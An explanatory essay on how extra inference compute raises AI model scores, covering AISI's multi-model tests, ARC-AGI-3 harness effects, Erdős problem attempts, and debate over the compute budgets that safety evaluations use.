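To show a gain without retraining, an experiment has to run one model at several compute budgets. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and the philosopher Toby Ord reprints them in his Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. In the first chart, accuracy rises with the compute used in the later stage of training, so the weights differ from point to point. In the second, accuracy rises with inference compute, and only this chart shows what the model gains from thinking longer. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* describes this rise as constant in the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points.

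The same article treats o3's record scores as a continuation of the trend, but o3 is a different model with its own training, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the improvement came from longer thinking. Comparing a reasoning model with an older model that answers at once has the same flaw, because training the newer model to reason also changed its weights.

Snell and colleagues also studied inference compute in 2024, including how to divide it between long attempts and parallel ones. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) explains that they did so because performance on the hardest reasoning tasks improves far too slowly with pretraining alone.

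### Six models at larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since compared the same models at different amounts of computation on a wide range of tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same harness, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

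The table shows the models' average gain over their results at the budget that published evaluations typically use. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
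| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little, but its budget grew by only 37%. The rate of 9.2 points is a rough guess from a short stretch of the curve, although all six models were still improving at the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports a gain of about 25% (it is unclear whether this means percentage points) on the two software tests because it starts from 1 million tokens. Most of the improvement in software therefore came before the usual budgets ran out.

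The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The test contained only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems, and the paper gives a range of ±11 points. The HealthBench result is clearer, since all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

The scoring was generous, since an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In half the runs, the harness also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Programmers can often get such feedback from tests, but it is unavailable for questions whose answers are unknown.

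Extra tokens also don't help a model that keeps repeating the same answer. In the runs with feedback, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench ended because the tokens ran out, compared with about 14% or fewer on the other tests. The remaining failures ended because the model had given at least three equivalent answers in a row.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the others. MIRI likewise found that the largest useful budget has grown over time. In AISI's tests, newer models also tended to improve faster once they began to succeed, but MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token.

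### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two, counting the ten short attempts as a success if at least one was right, which assumes a perfect verifier. With the total budget fixed at each test's limit, splitting it raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant reaching a set score. On the other three tests, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 percentage points.

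The difference probably comes from how much work an attempt requires. A model can answer a medical question in a few thousand tokens, but an attempt at a software task may fail because it ends too soon. On HealthBench, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 23,000 tokens, whereas on FrontierMath this took at least 9 million. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

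### Longer tasks in computer security

The best evidence that tests with the usual budgets underestimate what a model can do comes from computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

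AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. This works out to a horizon about 4.5 times as long for each tenfold increase in tokens.

Part of this gain may come from letting agents finish longer tasks, with little improvement in their thinking. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks need more compute, just as they need more hours from a person, and that compute should grow roughly in proportion to those hours. An agent that is stopped after 2.5 million tokens may fail a ten-hour task because it ran out of tokens before it could finish. Compared with proportional growth, AISI's agents had diminishing returns,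 since they used nearly three times as many tokens per hour of human work at the longer horizon.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, the horizon AISI measured doubled every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and every 40 to 50 days at 50 million, according to The Decoder. AISI keeps the lower limit in some tests because without it, models succeed so often that the horizon cannot be calculated.

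Harder tests avoid that problem but cost more to run. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In such tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview kept doing better with more tokens, up to AISI's limit of 100 million.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares how many actions a model takes with how many people take. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that built it, tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning-effort settings and with two harnesses. The Standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction.

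| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the same model's best results with two different harnesses. The higher score cost about $7,000 less, so extra compute can't explain the difference. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

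With the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to max more than tripled the score and cut the cost by almost a third, probably because better thinking before each move avoided many wasted moves. Since more reasoning effort didn't mean more total compute, the table doesn't show how much the score gains from a tenfold increase in compute.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has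 an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its finding. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that a harness from Nvidia took a rival's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### Unsolved problems at $300 and above

Epoch AI tested five models on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's hundreds of problems, picked ones that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and important. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof that Lean accepted. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

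Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, mostly to see whether it could solve more problems. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Spending rose about elevenfold, and the share solved rose from 3% to 7%, or about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. This is a rough measurement, because Epoch AI also varied the agent's set-up and tried some problems more often than others.

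The costs of the individual solutions suggest that larger budgets per attempt mattered, as well as the number of attempts. The three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each to solve, all above the official limit. But luck also mattered, since Astra solved one of the first two problems in all six attempts at costs ranging from $47 to $271. Most of the money was spent on problems that Astra never solved.

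Writing the proof in Lean adds to the difficulty. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model can therefore find the right idea and still run out of money before it finishes the Lean proof.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, counting solutions from any source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 solutions did not all come from one model under the same conditions, so they don't show how Astra would perform with a larger budget.

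### Two readings of the same curves

Brown thinks these curves should change how researchers test models. In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, he says that a single score per test clearly stopped making sense once reasoning models arrived. In his 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes reporting performance against compute and revising companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic, expensive use.

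Brown's main concern is the budget of safety tests. In his slides, he puts the typical budget for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe at under $100, whereas a state could easily spend $10 million. He also sees expensive runs as a preview, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. Brown's employer sells inference compute, but AISI, which doesn't, has reached much the same conclusion about testing.

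However, going from $100 to $10 million takes five tenfold steps, and AISI's comparison of time horizons covers only 1.3 such steps. The curve can't safely be extended that far because it may flatten, as it did immediately on HealthBench. Brown accepts part of this difficulty, saying that the only way to be sure what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, considers a fixed budget good enough for most purposes when scores level off early. For other cases, it describes reporting the score at the point where further spending brings little improvement.

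Ord stresses that each equal gain on the o1 charts multiplies the compute required. AISI likewise says that in its security tests, even modest improvements on hard tasks need exponentially larger budgets.

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and each tenfold increase adds 11.7 points, the average for FrontierMath. Gaining 35 points would then raise the cost to $10,000 per attempt. An evaluator who runs 100 tasks five times each would pay $5 million instead of $5,000, and a company answering millions of requests a day could not afford it. But a state that needed to succeed at only one task might consider $10,000 cheap.

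So Brown and Ord can both be right about the same curve, because they have different users in mind. To help with either decision, Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In the security tests, this cost first fell as the budget grew, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rose as agents kept working on attempts that had already gone wrong. For the Erdős problems, it was about $10,000 in the official run and $44,000 across all attempts.

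### What longer thinking can't supply

Longer thinking helps only if the model has something useful to work with. In the same interview, Francois Chaubard asks Brown whether a model trained only on examples of bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, could arrive at merge sort, a much faster method, by thinking. Brown says probably not, and gives this as a reason to train models on varied data. If the model had even a small chance of finding merge sort, though, it would be easy to see that merge sort was faster. Search had a similar limit in backgammon, where it couldn't make up for a random starting policy.

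A model also can't deduce an arbitrary fact that it never learned and can't look up. If the right medical advice depends on a drug dose the model doesn't know, a longer chain of thought may only produce a more elaborate guess. This could be why HealthBench scores stayed flat, although McFadyen and colleagues say the harness or the grading may also be responsible.

Elapsed time is another constraint. A chain of thought is serial because each token depends on those before it, and Brown expects the delay to eventually become a bottleneck. Astra's two solutions in the official Erdős run took 15 and 16 hours. At the same speed, an attempt ten times as long would take more than six days, and one a hundred times as long over two months. Parallel attempts finish sooner, but Brown notes that they use compute less efficiently.

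### Why these gains don't convert into Elo points

In Hex and in AlphaGo's tests with more search threads, doubling the search added about 130 Elo points, so a tenfold increase added about 440. That raises a program's score against an equal opponent from 50% to 93%. If a model's success rate on FrontierMath rose from 50% to 61.7%, the gain by the same Elo formula would be only about 80 points.

The gain in a test score depends on which tasks the test contains, so these results do not show that search helps five times as much in Go. Suppose a model can do tasks of up to 2 hours on a small computing budget and up to 14 hours on a large one. The larger budget adds nothing on a test where every task takes less than an hour, but it raises the score from 0 to 100% on a test where every task takes between 5 and 10 hours. Elo ratings also depend on the choice of opponents, but two versions of a Go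 program can always play each other, and the stronger one will win more often.

Poker results don't translate to language models either, because exploitability has no clear equivalent when a model is proving a theorem, and Brown's factor of 100,000 refers to the size of a lookup table.

Language models also have no equivalent of the raw network. Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, in a harness that preserved its earlier work, so that setting can't serve as a baseline without computation.

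Go programs and language models are most alike in when extra computation helps. AISI finds the largest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, computer security and mathematics. A Go program can do both with any line of play. The ARC-AGI-3 results also roughly resemble those of Darkforest, which played better with a shorter list of candidate moves. In both cases, a fixed network performed better because the software around it made better use of the computation.
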